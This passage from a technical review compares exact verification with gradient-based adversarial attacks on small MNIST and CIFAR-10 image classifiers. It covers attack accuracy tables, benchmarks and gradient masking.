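To test adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 ℓ∞ problems that Reluplex had finished on both the defended and undefended networks. Adversarial training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (They call this an improvement of 423%, but the increase is 323%.) These distances are proven minimums, so no future attack can find closer adversarial examples for these problems. On 7 of the 35 problems, however, the closest adversarial example was nearer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

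The factor of 4.2 probably overstates the defence's benefit. On the normally trained network, the problems Reluplex finished were mostly those with close adversarial examples. The attack's distances averaged 0.042 on those problems and about 0.078 on the others. Over all 90 problems, the attack's average distance rose from 0.063 to 0.219 with adversarial training, a factor of 3.5.

The attack alone would have led to much the same conclusion, since its distances on the 35 problems rose by a factor of 4.3. The exact distances showed that the network had not merely learned to resist gradient attacks. That should have widened the gap between the attack's distances and the true minimum distances, but the gap was about 12% on both networks. LeNet, which Bastani and colleagues had trained on examples from a weaker attack, failed a similar check.

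Reluplex also finished more than twice as many ℓ∞ problems on the adversarially trained network as on the normally trained one. Carlini and colleagues suspected that fewer of its neurons switched between active and inactive, but found no significant difference when they compared neuron states at each image and its adversarial example. That comparison covers only two points per problem. Seck and colleagues later sampled whole neighbourhoods and found fewer unstable neurons after adversarial training.

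### How many images does a gradient attack miss?

Tjeng and colleagues found that a small convolutional MNIST network has an exact robust error of 4.38% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. This error includes 249 images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within that radius. Projected gradient descent failed to find one for 27 of these images, or 11%.

The table gives the same calculation for all 11 tested combinations of network and radius. The last column is the share of attackable images that projected gradient descent missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly before any attack. An asterisk marks an exact robust error. The other solver figures are lower bounds, so the true share missed may be higher in those rows.

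| Network and training | Radius | Ordinary error (%) | Robust error, gradient attack (%) | Robust error, solver (%) | Attackable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38* | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 3% |
| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74* | 12% |
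| MNIST, one layer of 500, certified | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 28% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68* | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79* | 21% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16 | 19.70 | 24.12 | 34% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98* | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14 | 48.23 | 49.84 | 15% |
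| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93 | 76.52 | 77.29 | 18% |

The low 3% figure is the least certain, because the solver left so many images undecided on that network that the attack could have missed up to half of the attackable ones.

Tjeng and colleagues also grouped MNIST images by minimal adversarial distance to see which ones the attack missed, running it from one random starting point per image. The attack nearly always succeeded when this distance was well below the radius, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the radius.

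The seven-region network shows why. Its closest adversarial example is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.5 from the seed. Suppose the attack starts at a random point within 1.6 of the seed and takes small steps that lower A's lead, staying within that distance. In region 100 the lead is 3 − x₁, so the attack moves right until it stops at x₁ = 1.6, where A still leads by 1.4. In region 000 the lead is constant, so the attack doesn't move. In region 010 it moves straight up and stops at x₂ = 1.6, again with A ahead. Only starting points in region 110 lead to an adversarial example, and they make up 15% of the permitted square. If the limit is raised to 3.2, every starting point outside region 000 leads to one, and the share rises to 77%.

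In this example, twenty random restarts would almost certainly be enough at the smaller radius. But with 784 pixels, the useful starting points may be too rare to find by chance. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network so that many of its closest adversarial examples lie just inside the radius, which would make the network seem robust when tested with a gradient attack even though it isn't.

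### Seven attacks against exact distances

The largest comparison with exact distances is in Marro and Lombardi's *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). They trained 18 small networks, nine each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also stabilises neurons. They ran seven attacks on more than 2,200 images per dataset and computed the exact ℓ∞ distances with Tjeng and colleagues' program. The whole process took about 45,000 processor-core hours. They published the adversarial examples as the UG100 dataset so others can test new attacks against known minimums.

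The table shows how far the attacks' distances were above the exact ones, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method, a close relative | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel-Bethge, which follows the decision boundary | 18.5% | 509% |
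| Single gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Closest example from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No single attack was best on both datasets. An attack with a poor average can still improve the combination, because it may do well on images where the others fail. Without Brendel-Bethge, the combined error on MNIST would have risen from 4.1% to 6.8%. More computation helped much less than including this attack. With faster settings, all seven attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, and the combined errors were 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

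For all six architectures, the combined error was larger after adversarial training than after normal training, so the attacks were less accurate on the networks whose robustness people most want to measure. On one convolutional MNIST network, the error rose from 4.5% to 8.8%, and the share of the attacks' distances within one pixel step (1/255) of the exact value fell from 97% to 49%.

Marro and Lombardi left out images for which the solver could not prove a minimum. These made up 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, but over 40% on two CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks may do worse on the excluded images, since images that are hard for the solver could also be hard for the attacks. On the smallest CIFAR-10 architecture, the solver proved a minimum for every image and the combined errors were 2.1% to 3.1%, so exclusions can't explain the good results there.

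The attacks' errors were also predictable enough to correct. Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that turns an attack's distance into a cautious estimate, which should exceed the exact distance only 1% of the time. They tested it on images they had not used for the fit, with both the slow and the fast settings. The estimate exceeded between 0.9% and 1.3% of the exact distances in 35 of the 36 combinations of network and settings, and 4.1% in the other. This would make attacks useful as quick, informal certificates, but fitting the line requires exact distances from the same network, so nobody can check whether the correction still works on a network too large for a solver.

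An average error of 4% is compatible with an attack that misses 43% of attackable images, partly because the 4% comes from seven attacks combined and the 43% from only one. Also, an error in distance affects the robust error only near the chosen radius. If every measured distance were 4% too high, an evaluation at radius 0.1 would miss only the images whose true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1. Networks trained to resist changes of size 0.1 may have many such images.

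### Larger networks without exact distances

For larger networks, benchmarks compare attacks with one another. Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and plot the share of images that would still be classified correctly at each radius. An attack scores 100 if its curve matches this one, and less the farther its curve lies above it. Their benchmark records the closest example an attack finds at any point in its run. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that many attack libraries instead return the result of the last step, even if an earlier step found a closer example.

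On CIFAR-10, the best single attacks scored 97.6 under ℓ∞, 92.9 under ℓ2 and 93.2 under ℓ1. The software implementation mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Two implementations of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size, scored 95.9 and 36.2 under ℓ2 on ImageNet. They used different error measures by default. An evaluator who used the lower-scoring one could have greatly overestimated a network's robustness.

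Scionis and colleagues combine attacks and divide a fixed number of passes through the network among them. They tested the combinations on 13 defended networks that they had not used to choose the attacks. Under ℓ2, a combination limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ1, a combination needed 12,000 passes to match or beat AutoAttack on all 13. Under ℓ∞, no combination matched or beat AutoAttack on more than 10, so AutoAttack is still stronger on some networks.

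Minimal distances are more informative than a robust error at one radius because they give the robust error at every radius. Changing the ℓ2 radius from its customary value moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

All these scores are relative to other attacks, because nobody knows the true minimums on such large networks.

### Defences that spoil gradients

Some defences leave adversarial examples in place but make them harder for gradient attacks to find, which researchers call gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a local gradient that doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The paper's plot of the defended network's error around an image was full of spikes and local minima, where plain gradient descent gets stuck.

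One of the networks that Cinà and colleagues tested has such a defence, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Under ℓ2, FAB scored about 97 on an undefended network and about 1 on this one. DeepFool's score fell from 67 to about 1. FAB still found an adversarial example for more than 90% of the images, but nearly all the examples were far from the original images. APGD scored 96 on the same network, so a varied set of attacks would have exposed the weakness. But if every attack in the pool had failed, the benchmark would not have detected the failure, because it compares attacks only with each other.

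Simple checks can reveal some of these cases. If an attack may change every pixel by any amount, it can turn an image into one of a different class, so robust accuracy must be 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read marks on ballot papers, reports one iterative attack that left 16% of images correctly classified even with no limit on the changes. The attack had failed, so the network's apparent robustness at smaller radii was also doubtful.

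Networks can also have adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss without showing such obvious signs. *SoundnessBench* (2024), the competition benchmark with planted adversarial examples, trains its networks adversarially to resist the examples that gradient attacks find. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in these networks where a basic gradient attack found none. This is the clearest evidence that a systematic search can find what gradient attacks miss, though the designers built the networks to make gradient attacks fail.

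Exact methods have played little part in exposing real defences that rely on gradient masking. Most of these defences use networks too large for exact distances to be computed. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used better attacks to break more than half of the defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Attacks can therefore reveal gradient masking too, but only when they succeed.

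### Do results on small networks carry over?

Carlini and colleagues argue that small networks are a fair test for a defence intended for large ones. They expect that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a solver can show the failure. They acknowledge that success on a small network does not guarantee success on a larger one. Their test would also not detect a defence that works on MNIST but fails on photographs.

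The accuracy of attacks is even harder to extrapolate. Marro and Lombardi's networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters and only one or two hidden layers, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified 32% to 56% of images correctly. For MNIST, the attacks had some of their smallest errors on the largest network in the study, so size alone doesn't seem to make attacks worse. But that network's architecture differed from the others', and none of the networks were deep.

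Results from somewhat larger networks differ on how much gradient attacks miss. BaB-Attack succeeded on less than 3% of the hard images that strong gradient attacks had failed on, though most of the others remain undecided. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes, the region search showed that projected gradient descent had missed most of the attackable images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. An error of a few percent is a reasonable guess for a normally trained network under a varied set of attacks, but there is no good basis for assuming so small an error for a defended network, especially under a norm it was not trained for.
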